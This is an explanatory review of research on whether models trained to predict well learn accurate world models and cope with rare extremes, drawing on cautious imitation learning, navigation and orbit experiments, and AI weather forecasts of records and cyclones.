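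The imitator keeps a list of plausible models of the demonstrator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any model gives, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. For example, suppose one model gives a 50% chance that the operator would open a valve and a 50% chance that she would leave it shut, while another gives 30% and 70%. The imitator opens the valve with probability 30%, leaves it shut with probability 50%, and asks the operator with probability 20%. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

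As long as the true model is on the list, the imitator's own probability of taking an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's. The imitator may also ask the demonstrator, who may then choose that action herself. If the imitator asks with probability *q*, the action is therefore at most 1 + *q* times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. These factors multiply over a run, so with a 1% chance of asking at each of 100 steps, no event can become more than about 2.7 times as likely.

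Cohen and colleagues prove that questions become rarer over time, although they may never stop. From this they derive a general upper limit on the probability of a bad event, given its probability *p* under the demonstrator. The limit shrinks with *p*, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/*p*))³, and the constants are enormous. In a run of 1,000 steps with two possible actions, a prior probability of one half on the true model, and a cutoff for the list that keeps the true model on it with at least 98% probability, the limit falls below 1 only if *p* is less than about 10^(−21,000). No real hazard is that unlikely, so the theorem shows that such a guarantee can exist but doesn't give a usable number.

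The imitator did much better in a small simulation. It had to copy a travel agent whose clients leave if the restaurant recommendations they get stop matching their tastes, and it started with about half a million possible models of her. In 32,768 steps it queried her about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. That is promising, but the true model was among the half-million. The theorem also requires the true model to be among the candidates, an assumption Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many realistic settings.

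### What people and animals learn from experience

Natural learners also depend on feedback from actions they survive. Denrell and March (2001) describe the resulting pattern of errors, the *hot stove effect*, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Learners repeat what has worked and avoid what has hurt them, so they discover when they have overrated something because they keep trying it, but they never discover that they have underrated something they avoid.

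Suppose a new option gives a reward of 3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1, and each learner drops any option whose average reward so far is negative. Half the learners get −1 on their first try and never return, so they continue to underestimate a good option. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias remains even if learners choose the option less often instead of dropping it, and that most Bayesian learners also underestimate an option's value.

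Feedback can fail to prevent catastrophic errors, even though it tends to remove overconfidence and leave excess caution, because a learner can correct an overestimate only if it survives the correction. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 almost every time and kills the learner once in 10,000 tries. After 1,000 tries, about 90% of learners are still alive, and their experience favors continuing because they have only ever received the reward.

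Caution can also prevent a learner from getting the feedback it needs. If engineers stop asking the assistant about alloys after one bad answer, its developers receive no new cases about alloys, and the faults there remain. Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning makes learners more willing to try risky and new things, but also makes them stay longer with options that really are bad.

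Experiments on human choice show a related weakness with rare events. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reviews a common design in which people see two buttons on a screen. Each click draws a payoff from a distribution they don't know. In one version, they sample freely before making a single real choice. In another, every click is a real choice. Researchers compare their choices with those of people who read the probabilities and payoffs in advance.

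Ralph Hertwig, Ido Erev and others found that people who learn about rare outcomes from experience choose as though those outcomes were less likely than they are. People who read a description instead give rare outcomes too much weight. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* gives two common explanations for why people underweight rare outcomes when learning from experience. They may rely on their most recent experiences, which are usually of the common outcome, or they may take too few samples to encounter the rare one. For example, someone who clicks 20 times on a button with a 1% chance of a large loss per click has an 82% chance of never seeing the loss.

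Small samples are probably not the whole explanation. Ludvig and Spetch's *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (2011) found that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience rather than from a description, even when both outcomes have a 50% chance, so neither is rare. In their experiments, people who learned from experience took more risks for gains than for losses, the reverse of the usual pattern with described risks.

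*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found that people underweighted rare outcomes less when these were also the most extreme ones, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity. The payoffs were small and the setting was a laboratory, so the losses did not end anyone's ability to learn. Even an extreme outcome has to occur before people can learn from it.

### What a population can learn from deaths

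Natural selection has an advantage over the people in these experiments, because it depends on how much errors reduce survival and reproduction. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss built *error management theory* on this idea in 2000. They argue that when one kind of error is much more harmful than the other, selection favours a bias towards the less harmful one, even if that bias makes errors more frequent.

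Suppose a deer loses 1 unit of fitness by running from a harmless noise and 1,000 units by ignoring a wolf. It should run whenever the chance of a wolf is above about 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, the deer is wrong nearly every time it runs, so a training loss that only counted mistakes would teach it to stay put. Natural selection can therefore produce caution that training for accuracy would remove.

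But the strength of selection against an error depends on how often the error occurs, as well as how much harm it does. If running from noises loses the average deer one offspring in 10,000, and wolves have become so rare that running saves only one in a million, calmer deer will leave more offspring. Animals on islands without predators are often very tame. In the Galápagos, Charles Darwin pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. Such animals are well adapted to their recent environment, and that adaptation makes them vulnerable when a predator arrives.

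Individual learning can sometimes repair the loss quickly. In 2001 Joel Berger and colleagues studied moose in places where wolves and bears were returning after 50 to 130 years. The moose were highly vulnerable at first, and in Scandinavia brown bears killed adults at unusually high rates. But in the Yellowstone region, mothers that had lost calves to wolves became extremely sensitive to wolf howls, so their behaviour changed within one generation. These mothers could learn because they survived the attacks that killed their calves.

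A moose cannot learn from its own death, but the population can still become more wary, because more cautious animals survive and breed and because others learn from losses like these. One death is a low-stakes event for the population, but it is irreversible for the moose, which the population's eventual improvement does not help. If one event can kill every member, the population is in the same position as the individual, since no survivors remain for selection to act on.

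A widely used assistant might give the wrong pressure limit for tanks made of a particular alloy. After one tank bursts, its developers can correct the answer for every other plant, much faster than natural selection could correct an error in a population of animals. But animals in a population differ, so some may already be cautious enough when a new danger appears. Copies of the assistant all have the same parameters, so if the developers don't hear about the alloy in time, the same wrong limit can reach a hundred plants before the first tank bursts.

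## Does accurate prediction force a model to represent the world correctly?

Until someone reports the wrong limit for the alloy, every plant depends on what the assistant learned before release. The selection argument would hold even before then if the assistant could predict well only by learning how pressure, heat and metal behave. Researchers call such knowledge a *world model*, an internal account of the world's possible states and how it moves between them. The strongest support for the argument comes from theorems that certain capable systems must have a world model.

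### Decisions that reveal a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about agents that cope with changes in their surroundings. A *causal model* specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it also predicts what happens when someone changes one of them. Suppose an agent makes a single decision from what it observes, and its regret (its shortfall against the best policy) is at most δ after every change in a very large set, which includes forcing any variable to a chosen value and picking at random among such changes. Then, for almost all environments, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward.

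An invented example illustrates the proof. An assistant labels tanks safe or unsafe without seeing their temperature. The penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a missed danger, so it should answer "unsafe" whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. Cold tanks are never dangerous, hot tanks are dangerous with an unknown probability *r*, and an experimenter tells the assistant that a share *p* of the tanks is hot. A perfect assistant changes its answer when *p* × *r* reaches 1%. If it switches at *p* = 20%, then *r* must be 5%, so the experimenter can learn this causal fact from the answers alone.

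If the assistant's regret can be as high as 0.1, it can switch anywhere between 18% and 22%, and the estimate of *r* falls between 4.5% and 5.6%. In general, Richens and Everitt show that the error in the recovered probabilities is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. Weak causes can drop out of the model. In the example, the assistant could ignore anything that raises the danger by less than 0.1 percentage points, and an increase close to that size is a large risk if the danger is a burst tank.

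The theorem covers only decisions that do not change what determines the reward, so it applies to labelling tanks but not to adjusting valves. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction.

### Goals with many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do change the world. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see all of them, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal up to that depth with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine each transition probability *P* in the environment with an error of at most

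√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and checking which half it pursues. For example, the agent might have to open a valve 100 times and see the pressure rise either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If the agent's preference switches when *k* is about 30, the pressure rises about 30% of the time.

With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an even chance is at most about 0.07. For a transition with a probability of one in a million, the permitted error is about 0.00015, which is 150 times the probability itself, so the bound allows an agent that acts as if the event were impossible. The bound falls below the true probability only for goals more than two million steps deep. Richens and colleagues say that an imperfect agent may not need to learn some low-probability transitions. They also prove that an agent concerned only with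 the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, because it can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, so it does not cover irreversible catastrophes, such as a burst tank that nobody can repair. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes other assumptions, extending the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to a narrower set of goals.

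### Why a low loss does not meet the conditions

Both theorems assume competence across a great many situations, which is a much stronger condition than a low average loss. Suppose the assistant mishandles a hazard that occurs in one request in a hundred million. Its regret in training is almost zero, but one of the changes in Richens and Everitt's set puts the hazard in every request, and after that change the assistant always fails. Their theorem therefore does not apply to it. Inferring from a low loss that the assistant must have a good causal model, and from the model that it must be robust, would be circular because the theorem assumes robustness. The theorem does imply that a system with a badly wrong causal model will do badly after some change in the set.

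The theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem put no useful limit on the error of the world model recovered from their choices, yet that model's average error was low. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered goals of greater depth *n*. This is decent evidence that an agent with low average regret on long tasks knows most of its environment, at least when the environment is this small. But the average error can be low even when the model is badly wrong about one transition. The theorem also proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

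### A player that ignores the board

Perfect prediction would be enough to ensure that a model represents the world correctly, without any assumption about goals. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. If, after every legal history, a model gives some probability to every legal next move and none to any illegal one, it has recovered the rules completely. However, a model can come very close to this standard without having learned anything.

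The paper's example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if its column is full. The model picks each column with probability 1/7, whatever the board looks like. When the columns are 1,000 discs high, it predicts a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so it is full at only one of its 1,001 possible heights. On (1,000/1,001)⁷ of boards, or 99.3%, no column is full and every move is legal. Averaged over all boards, the chance of an illegal move is one in 1,001. But when only one column is still open, the chance is six in seven. The worst error rate is more than 800 times the average because the model does not represent where the discs are.

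Checking one move at a time can miss errors in a model's representation of the board, because two different boards can allow the same moves for a long time. The *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, but that sequence may be hard to find. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest such sequence has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves don't distinguish the two boards.

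Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations:

- *Compression* tests whether the model accepts the same continuations after two different histories that lead to the same state.
- *Distinction* tests whether it accepts different continuations after histories that lead to different states. Its precision is the share of the differences drawn by the model that are real, and its recall is the share of real differences that the model finds.

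A perfect world model scores 1 on each measure. The Connect-4 model has a recall of 0 because it never distinguishes between boards.

### Taxi directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried the tests on models trained on routes through Manhattan. They generated the routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One dataset contained the shortest routes (120 million tokens). Another contained "noisy" shortest routes, computed after randomly altering the street lengths (1.7 billion tokens). The third contained random walks that eventually reached the destination (4.7 billion tokens). Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and then the compass direction of every turn.

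They trained transformers with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next turn. For each dataset, they kept the model that did better on held-out routes, which was the smaller one for shortest routes and the larger one for the other two.

The models performed very well by ordinary standards. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns. Between 96% and 99% of complete routes between pairs of places not in the training data were valid. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear readout of the models' internal state identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

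Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a route to the destination. The table shows the scores on the new tests and the share of routes that stayed valid.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
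| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

In the 1% column, the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, only about a third of routes would contain one. A single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of those routes, the kind of compounding error that Ross and Bagnell described.

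Occasional slips from an otherwise correct map do not explain the random-walk model's mistakes. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the model's routes, using a method that interpreted the routes in the model's favor wherever possible. The result still included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

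### Why varied routes helped

After a wrong turn, a driver is at a new corner but has the same destination. The training data may well include a route from that corner to that destination. To use it, the model has to treat the two situations as the same even though it reached the corner differently, and compression measures this ability. Training on shortest routes does little to develop it because those routes contain no detours, whereas random walks reach the same corner in many roundabout ways.

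The random-walk model had 39 times as much data as the shortest-route model and many more parameters, which confounds the comparison. But the noisy-route model had as many parameters as the random-walk model and 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model, and it performed no better on detours than the shortest-route model did, so the variety of the training data seems to have mattered more than the quantity.

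Two models of the board game Othello showed the same pattern. They did similarly well on ordinary tests, but when Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves on them, the one trained on championship games failed, while the one trained on synthetic games still produced legal games almost every time. This is a problem for training on expert data alone, because logs from skilled plant operators are more like championship games than random walks.

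The random-walk results also show that a model can score poorly on a world-model test and still behave well. The random-walk model failed the compression test for half of the states, but 97% of its routes stayed valid when half of its turns were random detours. When Vafa and colleagues instead chose the model's lowest-ranked legal turn at 75% of steps, about half of its routes still reached their destination legally.

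### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits very accurately by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and answered questions about forces that Kepler's description could not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits makes the same advance.

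Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, about 20 billion tokens. On held-out solar systems, its predictions had an *R²* above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its force predictions were poor, though a few examples should have been enough if the model already relied on something like Newton's law.

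In a larger experiment, they searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. The true force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not involve distance at all. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task was feasible.

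In an Othello experiment from the same paper, Vafa and colleagues took a model already trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. This suggests that such models learn the parts of the position that their training loss depends on and lose some of the rest.

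*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the orbital failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the model began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from the tokens' internal codes had an *R²* of only 0.86, too imprecise for calculating distances and hence forces. More training data improved the readout, and using fewer bins improved it more.

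Liu and colleagues then gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up. These models learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers also limited the input to the most recent positions, the models developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

So an ordinary transformer can learn something like gravity from orbits, and the 2025 result was not a fixed limit. But training favoured Newton's account over Kepler's only after people who already knew the answer restricted the model's memory. Both accounts predict a lone planet's orbit well. Their predictions would differ if another star passed nearby, a case the training data did not contain. This is another example of underspecification, because the training data fit both ways of representing the orbit.

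### Changing what the model has to predict

If a model can reach low loss without representing the world correctly, developers can add a training objective. A transformer can use every earlier token whenever it makes a prediction, so it doesn't particularly need to maintain a compact summary of the current state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposes *next-latent prediction*, an added objective that encourages the transformer to maintain one. During training, a small second network receives the transformer's internal state and the next token, and predicts the transformer's next internal state. Leaving useful information out of the internal state makes this prediction worse, so training favors keeping it.

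Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the internal state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. As with perfect next-move prediction, the guarantee does not extend to a model that is merely very good. They tested the method on the Manhattan random walks, with random detours at 75% of steps:

| Training objective | Next turn legal | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
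|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 100% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 100% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next internal state | 100% | 0.71 | 95% |

The new objective clearly helped, but training the model to predict several future tokens made it just as robust to detours without better compression, so robustness and compression do not always improve together.

The next-token-only model did better than the 0.50 for compression and 74% for detours in the original study, probably in large part because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one. This gives the selection argument some support, since further training on the same objective improved the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But the share of legal turns was already close to 100% after one pass, so a developer who relied on next-turn accuracy could not tell the more robust model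 from the less robust one.

The benefits were smaller for ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In the better of two versions, next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2%, with mixed results on individual tests. Its next-token loss on held-out text was about 0.03 nats higher than with standard training. That difference is small, but it suggests that a model with lower loss isn't necessarily better.

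### Evidence from larger language models

The navigation, Othello and orbit models were all small and built for one task. A large language model learns from far more varied data, and the Manhattan results suggest this should help it represent the world correctly. Large language models have been tested less thoroughly, partly because outsiders cannot retrain a proprietary model or inspect it fully.

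Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. It scored 0.21 on compression, which measures this consistency. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. These models are now several generations old, and the puzzle is small enough that a model could in principle list every arrangement before answering.

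The 2025 orbit study included a small test of three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the missing values. Most results across five solar systems were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training text, so they presumably failed to recognise that it applied or to carry out hundreds of calculations correctly.

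Five solar systems are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a physicist might also miss the pattern in unlabelled numbers. But the same weakness would matter for the chemical tank, because an assistant may state the formula for a tank's pressure limit correctly and still answer a question about an unusual alloy by treating it like the common steels it resembles.

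## Can AI weather models forecast extremes missing from their training data?

The navigation and orbit models were laboratory exercises, but the same problem arises in AI weather models that forecasters already use. An AI weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead from its present state, then uses each prediction as the next input to extend the forecast to ten days or more. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Many minimise a squared error averaged over the globe.

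### Why weather is a good test

The average skill of these models is very high. As Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, recount, the AI model GraphCast beat HRES, the leading European physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. The later GenCast beat the European physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, on 97.2% of 1,320. (An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, which shows how uncertain the outcome is.)

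Weather services also record extremes when they happen, so researchers can compare forecasts of rare events with the outcomes. Physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, provide a second comparison. The same equations apply above the highest temperature on record. If a physics-based model forecasts an extreme that an AI model misses, the extreme was predictable. The two kinds of model are not fully independent, though. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that AI models still rely on physics-based ones for training data and each forecast's starting conditions.

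### Training without the strongest storms

The most direct test is to deliberately remove extremes from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, one of the earlier AI weather models, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the data.

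The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. For one version of the model, they removed every moment from 1979 to 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the training data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data but kept the strong storms. For two further versions, they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin each.

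Sun and colleagues trained five copies of each version from different random starting parameters, 25 models in all. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, counting a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
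| A random quarter of the data, without strong storms | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms worldwide | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms in the western Pacific only | In that basin, many storms fall well below 970 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms in the North Atlantic only | In that basin, many storms fall well below 970 hPa |

All the versions forecast global weather with similar accuracy. The version trained without strong storms also did about as well as the full version on weak cyclones and on the paths of strong ones, so what it lacked did not show up in any of the usual scores.

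The version trained without strong storms failed on Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. It first predicted that Lee would weaken, and it kept the pressure above 980 hPa in every forecast. The versions trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, about a day late. When started from a storm that was already very strong, the version without them again predicted weakening, as if the storm had to return to pressures found in the training data. A forecaster using this version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign that the forecast was wrong.

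This model's training data still included very low pressures, because cyclones outside the tropics often reach them. But temperature differences between air masses drive those storms, while heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones, so the relation between pressure and wind differs. What the model learned about low pressure from storms outside the tropics did not carry over to tropical cyclones.

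Training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean helped. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the full model on 3 of 13 cyclones in that region, and did much better than the version trained without any strong storms. This supports the selection argument, since the model evidently used some of the same computations in both oceans. However, as with the taxi routes, the model made good predictions without correctly learning all the physics behind them. Within about 200 km of the centre, even the full model's forecasts broke the normal balance between wind and pressure, about as much as forecasts from the version trained without strong storms.

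FourCastNet is an old model, and Sun and colleagues tested only one kind of extreme. They expect the limit to apply to newer models that learn in a similar way, but retraining those models from scratch takes much more compute.

### Rain in Dubai

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. In ERA5, the 12-hour total averaged 60 mm over a 100 km square around the city. The highest value for that square in the models' training data was 33 mm.

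GraphCast nevertheless forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead. There are two ways it could have done so, which Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, distinguish:

- *Extrapolation* means learning from weaker storms around Dubai and continuing the pattern to a stronger one.
- *Translocation* means learning from storms in other regions that were just as strong and worked in the same way.

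They found many storms of the second kind in the training data. Between 20 and 50 degrees north, cyclones with the same structure had often brought at least as much rain as Dubai received. They also traced which parts of the globe affected GraphCast's six-hour forecast for Dubai, and these stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They found no evidence of extrapolation.

The evidence for translocation is good but indirect. Proving it would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive. Having similar storms in the training data also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. FuXi, another AI model trained on the same period, correctly predicted the timing and location five days ahead but underestimated the rainfall, forecasting a peak below 33 mm.

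GraphCast also did poorly on the five heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023, all with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the shortage of such examples and partly to *spectral bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Spectral bias may cause a model to blur a narrow peak of heavy rain even when its training data included similar peaks.

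### Record heat, cold and wind

A single storm is a small sample. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any later value beyond these extremes as a record.

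In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce many heat records because it covers many grid cells and lasts several days. Even so, only about one in 1,100 temperature readings was a heat record.

Zhang and colleagues compared the physics-based model HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all readings. But HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The AI models predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones, so agreement between them is weak evidence that no record is coming.

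The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. If one heatwave beat the old record by 1°C and another by 4°C, the models typically underestimated the second by much more. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and it only mildly underestimated heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI models' pattern as an implicit soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and conclude that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

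### Why even a perfect average would miss records

Two papers from October 2026 dispute that conclusion: *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues). They argue that the pattern could appear in a model without that problem, because a model that minimises squared error learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes.

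Suppose the most anyone could know about a certain kind of day is that its temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The best forecast under squared error is then always 38°C. Days that beat the old record of 40°C average about 41.1°C, so the forecast is about 3.1°C too low on those days. On days that beat the record by at least 2°C, it is about 4.7°C too low on average. The error grows with the margin even for the best possible forecast, because the days were selected by their outcome.

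This explains the shape of the AI models' errors, but it can't fully explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run rather than a mean, yet one random draw per day from the same bell curve would also average 38°C over the record days. So HRES's forecasts must have contained more information about those days, or the comparison must have favoured HRES.

For temperature, how the AI models compare with HRES seems to depend heavily on the dataset used to grade them. Zhang and colleagues graded most of the AI models against ERA5, but graded HRES against the European Centre's own estimate of current conditions, which HRES starts from. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, grading all models against the same data. For the heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when graded against ERA5, and larger errors when graded against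 the Centre's estimate. For wind, HRES did better on observed records with either dataset. The evidence that AI models fail on records is therefore much stronger for wind than for temperature.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI models produce ensembles, which can include a record even when their mean does not. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models with IFS-ENS on weather from 2022. Their score covers all days and penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than IFS-ENS on heat records and 34 to 41% better on cold records. Three of the four also scored better on wind records, while a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse.

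Much of the advantage for heat came from days when no record fell. IFS-ENS forecast heat at least two standard deviations above the old record about eight times as often as it occurred. At that threshold, WeatherNext 2, one of the AI ensembles, scored 61% better than IFS-ENS over all days, but 18% worse when the researchers scored its full forecasts only for the events that happened. Only 28 such events occurred, many probably in the same heatwaves, so the 18% figure is weak evidence. Still, a better average over rare and ordinary days can come mostly from fewer false alarms. For cold, all four AI ensembles also outperformed IFS-ENS on the most extreme events that occurred.

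Wessel and colleagues measured misses more directly, by counting the heat records in 2022 that were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. Depending on the lead time, the share was 39 to 45% for the physics-based IFS-ENS and 9 to 17% for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the IFS-ENS share to between 9 and 16%, so its weakness on this measure was easy to fix. The AI ensembles still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

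The AI models' results are impressive, but some of the records may not have exceeded the extremes in WeatherNext 2's training data. Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years up to 2017, while the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts in *Beyond the record* was trained on data up to 2021.

### Good tracks, weak winds

Results for cyclones are more mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. For each storm, they measured how much probability the ensemble gave to the places where the storm went. FGN did better than IFS-ENS on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast on 78%. They left out 12 other storms because too few of the forecasts contained them. FGN was also better at placing the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure.

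However, its forecasts for the next several days had peak winds that were too weak, as did GenCast's, while those of IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference. The training data is probably part of the cause, because ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. FGN and GenCast were trained further on the European Centre's more detailed data, but their storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would have zero training loss and would still forecast cyclones that are too weak.

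FGN captured how a storm's peak wind and lowest pressure vary together, with a rank correlation of −0.83 in its forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data. That is encouraging, but FGN's training data included many strong cyclones, so these results concern rare cases and don't test whether it can forecast extremes missing from its training data.

A global average hides underestimated cyclone winds because cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model with the same error everywhere doubled its error inside every cyclone, its global mean error would rise by only 0.5%. Chalumeau and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, on storms from 2021 to 2023. The models' global scores were within about 1% of each other, but GenCast was 3 to 5% better near cyclones. Despite this better cyclone average, GenCast underestimated peak winds,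 the most dangerous quantity, more than FourCastNet 3 did for roughly the first six days.

The same thing happens with other extremes. Messori and colleagues describe a study of the western United States in which AI models were better on average than physics-based ones at forecasting several weeks ahead, but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves. The physics-based models predicted those cold waves reasonably well.

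### Which extremes defeat the models

A local record may not be new to a model trained on global data. The hottest February reading at one place in Siberia may be ordinary there in April, or ordinary in February a thousand kilometres south. Van Velthoven and colleagues also note that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. Neither Zhang and colleagues' test nor the two replies can therefore establish whether AI models extrapolate. The FourCastNet experiment is better evidence because its researchers knew that tropical cyclones of that strength were missing from the whole training set.

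Consistent with this, Messori and colleagues' review of 73 peer-reviewed papers found that AI models mostly do better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, while physics-based models tend to do better on intensity. The review also reports that physics-based models do better on record-breaking events, but its formal count excludes preprints. In one of the papers it covers, an AI model gave useful forecasts of Eurasian cold spells three to four weeks ahead, further ahead than physics-based systems could. The model was less skilful when the wind pattern was rare in its training data.

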